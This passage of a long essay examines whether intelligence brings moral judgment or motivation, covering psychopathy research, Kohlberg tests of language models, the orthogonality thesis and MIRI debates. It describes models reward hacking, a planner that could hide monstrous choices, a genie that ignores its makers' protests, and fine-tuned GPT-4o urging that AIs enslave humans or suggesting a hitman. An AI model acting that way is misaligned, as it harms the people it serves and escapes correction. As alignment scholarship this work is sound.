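Fourteen men are too few to establish what the title claims. On four of the eleven dilemmas in which the harm would benefit other people, the psychopaths approved of the harm 20 to 40 per cent more often than the other groups did, and a sample this small could easily miss a real difference. The researchers also asked "Would you X?", which is about what a man would do rather than whether it is right.

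Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 French students whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one person to save many, and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to make the sacrifice, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This fits "know but don't care" rather well. The evidence is fragile, though, because the overall result only just reached statistical significance and these were ordinary students, nine in ten of them women. Tassy and colleagues also suggested that Cima's group had found no difference because they asked for a judgment instead of a choice, but the earlier study had asked for a choice.

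*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation. In the unpublished studies, the correlation was close to zero. The correlation between psychopathy and the P score on the Defining Issues Test was somewhat stronger, at −0.22.

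Later studies with better dilemmas weakened this apparent support for Cima's conclusion. Someone who says "push" in the footbridge case may want to save the most lives or may simply not mind killing. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, covers 67 studies that separate these motives by varying whether an act does more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbids or requires it. People with stronger psychopathic traits were much less sensitive to moral norms (a correlation of −0.45). They were also slightly less concerned about consequences, so psychopaths don't coldly maximise welfare, contrary to what earlier studies suggested. In one experiment, some participants said what they personally found acceptable and others said what society would accept. In both groups, people high in psychopathy differed from the rest in how they responded to norms. They seem to know a little less about what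 others think is wrong, as well as caring less.

Ordinary dilemmas may also test the wrong thing. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that they test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling anything. It reports that psychopathic traits did affect judgments about causing fear in others.

*Psychopaths and blame*, by the philosopher Neil Levy, discusses a study in which offenders had to sort wrongs into moral ones, like hitting a waiter, and breaches of convention, like wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. Intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers. Overall psychopathy did not predict their answers, although its emotional component predicted worse sorting. Levy was not surprised, because an intelligent person can pick up the patterns in how other people use moral words. The researchers had also told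 the offenders that exactly half the items belonged in each group, which made the patterns easier to find.

Real psychopaths are therefore a less clear-cut example than the swindler who knows exactly what he owes. They still count against the idea that moral judgment brings motivation with it, because their behavior differs from their judgments much more than their judgments differ from other people's. Levy attributes their moral judgments to learning the patterns in other people's moral talk, which is close to how a language model is trained.

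### Thirteen models at the top of the scale

Researchers began giving Kohlberg-style tests to chatbots in 2023. In *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023), ChatGPT took a short version of the Defining Issues Test, said that Heinz should steal the drug, and scored about as well as undergraduates. In *Evaluating ChatGPT’s moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* (2024), Rashid, Skelly and colleagues used the psychologist Georg Lind's test of whether people rate arguments by their moral quality, even when the arguments oppose their own view. Over 50 runs each, GPT-3.5 averaged 19 out of 100 and GPT-4 averaged 29, just short of the range Lind calls high. The scores varied a lot from run to run, and the researchers didn't know whether the dilemmas were in the models' training data.

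In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (March 2026), the largest study of this kind, Kasat, Singh and colleagues gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 six dilemmas: Heinz, the trolley, an overloaded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. Each model answered every dilemma several times with no special guidance, with instructions to reason step by step, and in the role of a moral philosopher. Another language model then assigned each of the more than 600 answers to one of Kohlberg's stages.

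| Stage | Models' answers | Typical human answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

The models gave 86 per cent of their answers at stages 5 and 6, compared with about 20 per cent for people. Larger models tended to score higher, but grouping the models by size explained only 5 per cent of the variation in scores, and all 13 averages lay between 5.00 and 6.00. Ministral 8B, the smallest model, with about 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17, while GPT-4o averaged 5.22. Asking the models to answer as a moral philosopher raised the average from 5.20 to 5.61, but the difference was not statistically significant.

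At face value, these results contradict Kohlberg's ceiling, at least for machines, because a small model that is plainly weaker at logic than the large ones still argues like the rare adults at the top of his scale. Kasat and colleagues conclude instead that the scale has stopped measuring what it was meant to measure. They call the models' behavior "moral ventriloquism". On their reading, human raters reward answers that mention dignity, rights and universal principles, so training teaches models to use the language of mature moral reasoning without doing the reasoning.

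Their main evidence is what they call moral decoupling, where a model gives a stage 5 or 6 justification for a choice that fits stage 3 or 4. For example, a model might cite the universal principle that human life outranks property, then advise Heinz to obey the law because it is the law. Reasons and choices matched fairly well for most models. The mismatch was largest in three mid-sized models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large ones with extra training in reasoning. They also point out that each model stayed at nearly the same stage across dilemmas, and argue that a system that was really reasoning would respond to the differences between them.

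### How well the ventriloquism reading holds up

The study's figures for stage 4 are inconsistent. The overall results put 10 per cent of answers at stage 4, but in the model-by-model breakdown only GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout gave any, at about 11 per cent of each model's answers, which would be under 2 per cent of all answers. The human figures are also rough. Kasat and colleagues attribute them partly to the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare and didn't measure Kohlberg's stages. None of this is likely to overturn the basic finding, since nobody thinks most adults talk like stage 5 reasoners.

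The evidence for decoupling is weaker. The detailed plots classify each choice as breaking or following a rule, and treat rule-breaking as the choice a postconventional reasoner should make. Kohlberg's theory doesn't imply this. As Marshall and colleagues note, someone with a high P score may tell Heinz not to steal because theft undermines laws that hold society together. A model that gives this answer is consistent, but such a crude classification could count it as decoupled. Showing real incoherence would require reading the answers and finding reasons that don't support the choice.

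The models' steady stage across dilemmas is not a sign that reasoning is missing either, because Kohlberg expected people to reason at roughly one stage too. The models' choices also varied with the dilemma. They nearly always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise cases, nearly always followed it in the doctor's case, and were divided over Heinz and the lifeboat.

Three language models judged the stages, and no human rater checked their scores. Their averages were close, at 5.35, 5.42 and 5.47, but that doesn't show that they agreed about particular answers. All three had learned from human ratings, so they may give a 5 or 6 to anything that mentions human rights. Giving nearly every answer a 5 or 6 would also make each tested model's stage look steady across dilemmas, though Kasat and colleagues argue that a generous judge could not explain that steadiness. Moreover, Kohlberg's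 interviewers asked follow-up questions, which is how Turing's examiner would have caught someone repeating answers without understanding them.

A more serious difficulty is that the dilemmas may be too familiar. Heinz has appeared in psychology textbooks for decades, often next to sample answers for every stage, and the trolley problem is even more famous. A model's training data could include hundreds of stage 6 answers to Heinz. This makes it more plausible that the models are repeating what they were trained on, but harder to attribute their answers to training on human ratings, because learning to predict textbooks might be enough. Kasat and colleagues partly check this with a coding model that they say had less of the moral training and got lower scores, but its average of 5.33 was higher than those of six of the other twelve models, including GPT-4o. Less familiar dilemmas would help.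 *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) used one about Timmy, a software engineer whose duty at work conflicts with a personal one, though that dilemma has also been on the internet for years now.

Finally, Kasat and colleagues assume that if models had acquired moral reasoning, they would climb through the stages as they got bigger and settle around stage 4, like people. It is hard to see why. Children pass through stage 1 because they are small and other people punish them. A language model learns from the start from writing by adults, including judges and philosophers, and a bigger model is not an older version of a smaller one. Chess programs likewise never went through a beginner's phase of bringing the queen out too early. To look for development, researchers could test one model at many points during its training, which this study didn't do.

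There is good reason to distrust stage scores as a measure of moral competence in machines, but little evidence about whether the models have it. Kasat and colleagues say that ventriloquism is a hypothesis and that proving it would require looking inside the models. They also suggest an easier experiment, writing pairs of dilemmas in which the grand-sounding answer leads to the wrong act. For example, Heinz's wife might have only a mild cold, and the bottle he wants might be the last one the druggist has for a dying child. A model that still tells him to steal because life matters more than property has learned to repeat the argument without understanding when it applies.

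## The orthogonality thesis

In December 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen, told an internet mailing list that "the Powers will be ethical". By Powers he meant superintelligences, minds far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. This was one of the plainest statements of the motivation claim. Yudkowsky later gave up the claim, more publicly than most, and became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI.

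Yudkowsky's *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996) starts from the fact that most goals serve other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. The chain usually ends in a goal that evolution or upbringing supplied and nobody has justified. Yudkowsky thought that a mind able to question all its goals would look for one that justified itself, which he called the Meaning of Life. He also thought there was good reason to expect this goal to be the same for everybody. A superintelligence would therefore find out what was worth doing and do it, as long as the discovery could override the goals it started with. The post mentions this condition in half a sentence, and much of the later dispute about orthogonality is over whether it holds.

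He accepted that the result might be unpleasant, and wrote that if human lives had no objective meaning, he had no ethical objection to the Powers grinding people up for spare atoms. By September 1998, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he was still sure that the Powers would be ethical but no longer sure that their ethics would keep anyone alive.

Yudkowsky describes how he came to this view in *My Childhood Death Spiral*, one of a later series of autobiographical essays on the site Read the Sequences. He recalls someone objecting that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He thought this was plainly false, because he had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee. (In that puzzle, each of two people does better by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do.) He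 concluded that "superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality". But the chimpanzee example shows at most that some moral thinking requires intelligence. That is similar to the necessity claim, and it gives no reason to expect more intelligent minds to be kinder.

By 1997 Yudkowsky had a more elaborate argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility can't affect any choice. We should therefore act as if life has a meaning, and build a superintelligence to find out what it is. He later saw his main mistake as treating "should" as a kind of force, so that "any mind that derived a *should* would be bound by it". He had assumed that whatever logic could compel every possible mind to act would also be what people mean by "right".

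According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky first wondered in 2000 what would happen if superintelligences did not get their motives from pure logic. Some people, including Brian Atkins, who funded his research institute, would presumably still prefer not to be killed. So he began to ask how a programmer might write a fallback morality into a machine, which forced him to think about the parts of morality and how they work. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) treats benevolence as a matter of design.

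Yudkowsky gave up the old view completely some time after that, when he started to think of intelligence as an "optimization process", meaning anything that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he says the idea came from a device in a science fiction story he never finished. Such a process needs both a model of which actions lead to which outcomes and a utility function, which scores each outcome. A process with the same model but a different utility function will steer toward different outcomes. Yudkowsky concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity for no reason and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

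He wrote this years later, and admits that he distrusts his memory and can't bear to reread his old work. But the posts from the 1990s confirm that he held the early view, and as confidently as he remembers.

### What Bostrom and Armstrong claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the opposing view the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike an instrumental goal, such as money, which it wants as a means to something else. The thesis is that nearly every point on the graph represents a possible agent. A superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to making as many paperclips as possible.

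Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain he will feel on any future Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no position on this, because his thesis requires only that the man could still be superb at planning.

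The exceptions are fairly minor. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that strongly wanted to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long. Because of cases like the second, Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, calls the thesis false if taken literally. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), he defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not absurdly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

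For machines that people could build, Armstrong makes a weaker claim, that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. Someone who knows only that a machine is highly intelligent should therefore not infer that it is kind.

These two claims are easy to confuse. A brilliant and murderous machine might be possible even if every practical way of making machines brilliant also made them decent. In that case, learning that a machine was brilliant would be excellent evidence that it was decent. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* limits the thesis to the claim about which agents are possible. The space of possible designs contains AIs that make paperclips and AIs that are nice, but this doesn't imply anything about which ones people will want to build. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it might be very hard in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal,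 including one that respects human beings.

Yudkowsky has sometimes included more in the thesis. In a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, his summary included the claims that AIs are not automatically nice and that "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the view that anyone who judges an act to be right is thereby moved to do it. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and mistakenly assumed that the rest was jargon for roughly the same thing. Bostrom is careful not to deny internalism. He says that Hume's view that belief alone moves nobody supports the thesis, but that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. For example, an agent might be moved a little by its moral beliefs and much more by a standing desire for paperclips.

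### A planner with its sign reversed

The simplest argument for the thesis is to describe an agent and then change its goal. Suppose ten people in a flooded village need medicine, and a program has to choose between sending it by truck and by boat. The program predicts what each choice might lead to, then calculates its expected utility:

expected utility = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome)

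The utility of an outcome is the number of patients who recover. The truck will get through with probability 0.8, in which case all ten recover, and otherwise none do. The boat is certain to arrive, but so late that only six recover.

| Action | Expected utility | With the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | −8 |
| Boat | 1 × 6 = 6 | −6 |

The program picks the action with the highest score, so it sends the truck. With a minus sign in front of the utility function, the highest score is −6, and the program sends the boat because fewer people are likely to recover. If it could also send nothing, for a score of 0, it would do that.

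The reversed planner is just as good at its job as the original. It makes the same forecasts about the road and the patients, compares the same options and still picks the highest score. Deep Blue would have behaved similarly if IBM's engineers had reversed the sign of its evaluation. It would have examined as many positions a second as before in an effort to lose. (It would also have assumed that Kasparov was trying to lose.)

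We could also give the planner some moral knowledge. Suppose it can accurately predict what doctors would think of each choice, including that nearly all of them would condemn sending nothing. Reversing the utility function doesn't make these predictions any less accurate. The planner then makes a choice that it predicts people would consider monstrous, and the prediction might even help it hide what it is doing.

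Armstrong points out that the thesis is trivially true of machines with a separate, replaceable utility function. Neural networks, evolved programs and people are not built like this, so he needs other arguments for them. One concerns what he calls an Oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions about the world. Anyone who could build an Oracle could connect it to a much less intelligent machine with any goal they liked. The machine would use the Oracle to predict the result of each of its options, then choose the one that best served its goal. Together, the two would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who rejects the thesis therefore has to say that Oracles are impossible. That seems hard to defend, especially now that language models answer planning questions for people with all sorts of aims, although developers train them to refuse some.

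Armstrong also considers the claim that all superintelligences would converge on a few goals, such as those of the true morality. If so, builders with wicked aims would fail to make a superintelligence that shared those aims, even if they knew about the convergence and did everything they could to prevent it. He quotes a commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The joke is a little unfair, since a chess program is narrow and people who expect convergence usually have a general thinker in mind. The point about builders is better, though it leaves open the possibility that a superintelligence could not have certain goals, which Armstrong admits is harder to rule out.

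### Which of the three claims it denies

The orthogonality thesis contradicts the motivation claim. If a superintelligence can have making paperclips as its only goal, intelligence doesn't guarantee good motives. Someone could still hold that intelligent agents *usually* want to act morally. Only Armstrong's claim about inference counts against that view.

The thesis leaves open whether general intelligence is sufficient for moral judgment. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), accepts that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what it ought to do, and might write excellent papers on ethics. But if it wanted only paperclips, it would have no reason to act on its conclusions. Bostrom also allows that a superintelligence might lack some faculty it would need to understand morality fully.

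In an earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong argues against the instinct that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and all would then be well. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with the first half of this, the sufficiency claim, but implies that the second half does not follow from it.

The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an agent can have, not which agents can make moral judgments, so it has no bearing on the claim that moral judgment requires general intelligence. Accepting the thesis makes Delphi's verdicts on everyday situations no more or less surprising. The nearest connection is Bostrom's remark that a very simple system can't have very complicated motives. If caring about morality is complicated, this rules out systems as simple as a thermostat, which hardly anyone thought could care about morality.

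### What if moral truths motivate?

Yudkowsky's early view needed three assumptions, which later philosophers have stated more carefully: that there are objective moral truths, as moral realists believe; that a sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them; and that anyone who discovers them will be moved to act on them, which is a form of internalism. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He defends the orthogonality thesis and doubts that the Tall Order is true, but concedes that most of his case would fail if it were.

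The assumptions are fairly common among philosophers. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. The real figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

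Many internalists also believe only that moral judgment motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other motives can outweigh it. Neither view guarantees that a superintelligence would act on its moral judgments. Dung therefore considers the strongest version, on which nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being moved to do it.

Dung argues that even strong internalism doesn't help, because it is about what counts as a moral judgment. Philosophers have long discussed amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well but are not moved by it. (Psychopaths may be real, if imperfect, examples.) A strong internalist can accept that someone could lecture brilliantly on ethics and then commit robbery, but would say that the lecturer doesn't sincerely judge robbery to be wrong and uses the word "wrong" without fully meaning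 it. The same goes for a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies only that the machine's moral judgments are not genuine, which Dung calls "not comforting".

Dung's reply is convincing, but it weakens the sufficiency claim. On the strong internalist's definition, a superintelligence that doesn't care about morality makes no moral judgments, however good its answers are. So anyone who defends the link between judgment and motivation this way has to give up the claim that intelligence is sufficient for judgment. On the broad definition, where any verdict counts as a judgment, the machine can judge perfectly well without caring about morality.

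A moral realist can still argue that a truly intelligent mind would understand moral concepts properly, and that this understanding includes caring about morality. That position is coherent, but it builds a good deal of morality into the definition of intelligence.

Even if the Tall Order is true, it might not be good news for people. Häggström considers the possibility that pleasure is the only thing of value. If so, a superintelligence that acted on this truth might convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Yudkowsky had a similar thought in 1998, when he expected the Powers to be ethical but was no longer sure they would spare anyone.

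### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon object to how other authors use the thesis. The usual argument that AI could destroy humanity has two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it must mean general intelligence, of the kind people have, because a machine would need that to escape human control. In the second, it must mean instrumental intelligence. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow.

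Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect such a machine to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that it would win more often if it killed all humans. They don't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that it is better to keep a promise than to break it. Müller and Cannon ask why it would realise the first kind of thing but not the second. A program that starts to think about its power supply is already considering more than the game, much as an adult does who lets a child win at chess. If it can do that, they see no reason why it couldn't also ask whether winning is worth it.

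Häggström replies that a superintelligence could ask, since it can consider any thought that a person can. But considering a thought doesn't mean accepting it, and intelligence also involves rejecting some thoughts, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. He says that an agent that cares only about Go takes "better" to mean "leading to more wins", so it will reject the statement that keeping promises is better, other things being equal.

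A problem with this argument is that a machine that always took "better" to mean "better for winning at Go" would misunderstand most conversations. In a stronger argument, he supposes that "negative utility" means something independent of the machine's goal, such as breaking the Ten Commandments. The machine can then agree that killing everyone would break them and reply, in effect, "Yes, but so what". It understands and accepts the moral claim but sees no reason to act on it.

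He also explains why reflection might leave a goal unchanged. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers devoting itself to preserving ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to, and switching would usually lead to fewer, so it keeps its goal. It would switch for the sake of paperclips if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip it could find unless the maximiser changed its goal, and promised 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did.

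Müller and Cannon can answer that people sometimes revise their goals after reflection. Häggström suggests that people are flexible because they are confused about what they ultimately want, if they want anything ultimately. Dung replies that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which they don't revise either, or that people and machines may just differ in this respect.

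The argument therefore depends on whether a superintelligence would have a fixed final goal. Häggström admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because he assumes the goal is stable and then shows that the agent would protect it. Müller and Cannon give good reasons to think that a general intelligence could reflect on its goals, but much less reason to think that reflection would lead it to moral ones. A miser who reflects on his life, for example, may become more committed to money.

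### Does morality come with intelligence by default?

The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested a more modest link, which Dung discusses. Learning to notice morally relevant features of a situation may depend on the same abilities as learning to notice its other relevant features. If so, morality might be hard to remove from a highly intelligent system without damaging the rest of it. Railton's view is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, because he doesn't say that every possible superintelligence must be moral, but it would make the thesis much less alarming.

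Dung answers that this confuses being able to recognise moral considerations with caring about them. To undermine the thesis, he says, someone would have to show that an agent can't acquire certain problem-solving abilities unless it has certain goals. Current methods give some reason to doubt that abilities depend on goals in this way. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely in future. Programmers can choose almost any reward, and the program can become very good at earning it, even if it is a bad one. Some programs that play video games have learned to move in circles endlessly because this collects points.

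Running a company or doing original science is far more complex than playing a video game. Dung leaves open whether a program could learn to solve a wide range of complex real problems no matter which reward it was trained on. If only some rewards work, a program's abilities would indirectly limit its goals.

Another common reason for doubting the thesis is that education seems to improve people. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023) quotes Scott Aaronson as saying that nobody who really accepts the practical version of the thesis can regard education and knowledge as "instruments for moral betterment". According to Dung's summary of his own article, Aaronson has also pointed out that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, while much of the German population did.

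This evidence is weaker than it looks. Many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish, and the regime had dismissed them from their posts, so they didn't need unusual insight to see what was wrong with it. That list is also far from a fair sample, as is Armstrong's own list of counterexamples, which includes Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate in physics and a committed Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, the army microbiologist who directed Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners.

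Education may well make people better on average, but schools pass on moral views and habits as well as teaching people how to think, and most pupils already care about others. A student who learns that a factory's waste is poisoning children downstream will probably object because she doesn't want children to be poisoned, while a swindler can use the same course to learn which chemicals the inspectors don't test for.

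The objection therefore doesn't refute Bostrom's claim about possible agents. But Aaronson was talking about the practical version of the thesis, and he has a point there. If cleverer and better-educated people really are kinder, then intelligence is some evidence about the goals of the minds we know best. Myers and Everett found that ordinary people extend this inference to machines. Whether it holds for machines is an empirical question that thought experiments about paperclip maximisers can't settle.

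### Training a model to write bad code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered only with code that had a security flaw, without any warning. For example, when a user asked for a function to copy a file, the code also let everyone on the computer change the copy.

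As expected, the model wrote insecure code in response to more than 80 per cent of new requests. It also changed in ways that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user fed up with her husband might hire a hitman. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted human values, and the researchers counted scores below 30 as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent.

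Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, and ran three comparisons to find its cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but did not become broadly misaligned. In the third comparison, the researchers used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. The broad misalignment did not appear. The code alone can't have been responsible, so the researchers suspect that the intention it implies matters. A programmer who secretly gives people dangerous code is malicious, and the model seems to have learned to behave like someone malicious.

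Later experiments produced the same effect with other training data. The researchers used lists of numbers, often including 666 and 911, that a model had generated when told to be evil. Another team trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips for extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. The effect also appeared in models with no earlier training in good behaviour, so it doesn't depend on that training having gone wrong.

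### What the experiment can and can't tell us about orthogonality

Training on a few thousand examples changed the model's conduct a great deal, but apparently changed its abilities much less. It could still program, answer questions in fluent English and make relevant suggestions. However, the evidence about ability is indirect. According to the paper's supplementary notes, the researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence, so the remaining ones were bound to make sense. Comparing the model's scores on unrelated tests, such as chemistry or law, before and after the training would be a better check.

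The more capable models were generally more affected by the bad training, the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence brought good motives with it. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, showed almost no emergent misalignment, and GPT-4.1 showed more than GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues think this is because it takes fairly sophisticated reasoning to infer a malicious intention from some code and apply it to questions about husbands. The more capable models were better at working out what kind of character the examples implied, and then behaved like it.

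None of this proves the orthogonality thesis. These models are not superintelligent, so someone who expects morality to arrive only at a much higher level of intelligence could still be right. The models also did not acquire a new final goal in Bostrom's sense. GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to four out of five questions, whereas a paperclip maximiser would be far more consistent, and the researchers describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and "non-goal-directed". Finally, the experiment produced only one fairly familiar kind of villain, while the thesis covers more or less any goal.

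In one respect, the results fit badly with a graph on which goals vary freely. When the researchers changed how the model wrote code, its opinions about Nazis changed too. Other researchers have found patterns of activity inside such models that correspond to a "toxic persona", and can make misalignment stronger or weaker by adjusting them. The moral direction that Schramowski and his colleagues found in BERT is a similar pattern. If different forms of good or bad conduct tend to go together like this, training may produce some combinations of goals much more easily than others. Railton might find that encouraging, but training can evidently shift these forms of conduct together toward bad as well as good.

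One team also found that further training on a fairly small number of harmless examples greatly reduced the misalignment, even when the examples came from a different subject. Nothing suggests that the model had to become more intelligent to behave better.

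## The dispute over what GPT-4's moral answers showed

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, and users soon found that it gave sensible answers to most everyday moral questions. It also generally did what they meant, even when they worded their requests badly. Some people thought this was embarrassing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded, because its writers had spent years illustrating the dangers of AI with machines that grant wishes too literally. MIRI's staff answered that they had always expected a clever machine to understand what people wanted, but feared that it wouldn't care.

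In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, argued on the forum LessWrong that this answer left something out. He separated three problems:

- Understanding: an AI has to know what people value.
- Value identification: people have to get from it an explicit function that they can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones, about as reliably as an ordinary person would.
- Caring: an AI has to pursue those values.

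The first problem is about moral knowledge, the second about getting moral judgments on request, and the third about moral motivation. A system could solve the first without solving the second, because it might lie about what it knows or stay silent, like a witness who saw the burglar but won't talk to the police. It could also solve the second without the third, just as a kitchen inspector may be very good at telling safe restaurants from dangerous ones without caring whether the customers get ill.

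Barnett claimed that MIRI had described value identification as hard, and that GPT-4 showed it to be easier than they had suggested. He agreed that MIRI had never thought a superintelligence would fail to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about them.

### The mother in the burning building

Much of the argument was about how to read old essays. Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which dates from 2007, imagined a device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until things turn out as the user specified. The user can also give each outcome its own chance of causing a reset, which changes how likely the outcomes are:

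odds afterwards = odds before × (chance that the first outcome escapes a reset ÷ chance that the second does)

The odds of tails against heads on a fair coin start at 1 to 1. If heads causes a reset 99 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent, and no reset happens, the odds become 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99 to 1.

Suppose your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't go in because you use a wheelchair. The pump can't interpret English, but it can recognise her from a photograph, so you set it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. Suppose also that, without the pump, a rescuer carrying her 20 metres is 100 times as likely as a gas explosion throwing her 200 metres. If the pump resets all but one in a million rescues and all but one in a hundred explosions, it multiplies the odds of the explosion relative to the rescue by 10,000. The explosion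 is then 100 times as likely as the rescue, and in the story the gas main does blow up.

You could forbid explosions, but then she might fall out of a window and break her neck. You also care whether she is burned or terrified, and whether the family dog dies fetching help. You can't foresee which of these values will matter. Yudkowsky says a description covering all the judgments you would make could be finite, but it couldn't be short. He concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

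In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay, complaining that people were misrepresenting it as a claim that superintelligences would struggle to understand human values. He pointed out that the pump isn't an AI. He wrote that the essay was about how complicated human values are, which matters because someone has to get a superintelligence to *want* them.

The point about the pump is a little lawyerly, since readers had some reason to think the story was about AI. *value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 introduction to AI risk, retells it and recommends the Outcome Pump as a more accurate picture of advanced AI than a super-butler. But the rest of the note fits the original essay, which concludes that a genie is safe only if it shares the values that led you to make the wish.

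### The genie and the broom

Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, wrote the second disputed text, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, in 2013. He was answering Richard Loosemore, who had argued that a machine unable to tell "maximize human pleasure" from putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be too confused to be dangerous. Loosemore's argument seems to imply that if a machine is clever enough to threaten us, we need only tell it to be good.

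Bensinger replied that the programmers must write the goals for a much simpler machine, the "seed", which then improves itself into a superintelligence. The seed may be unable to understand "be good", so the programmers must spell out what it should aim for. If they get this slightly wrong, the superintelligence will understand the mistake perfectly and still pursue the goal it was given. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* attributes the same view to Yudkowsky, that the machine would listen to people's protests about the dopamine drip, understand that its programmers now regretted the goal, and carry on.

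Barnett stressed that this genie is obedient in that it cares a great deal about the goal its makers gave it, but it doesn't care at all what they meant.

The third text was a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, MIRI's long-time head. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. One problem was that Mickey's instruction left out nearly everything else he cared about, such as a dry floor. A machine that scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise also has a reason to keep pouring, because another bucket slightly raises the chance that the cauldron is full.

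### Barnett's case

Barnett thought these texts showed that MIRI had worried about two separate things. In his talk, Soares had said the critical work lay both in the process for learning the right objective and in the step that makes the machine pursue it. In a 2016 paper, he had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task."

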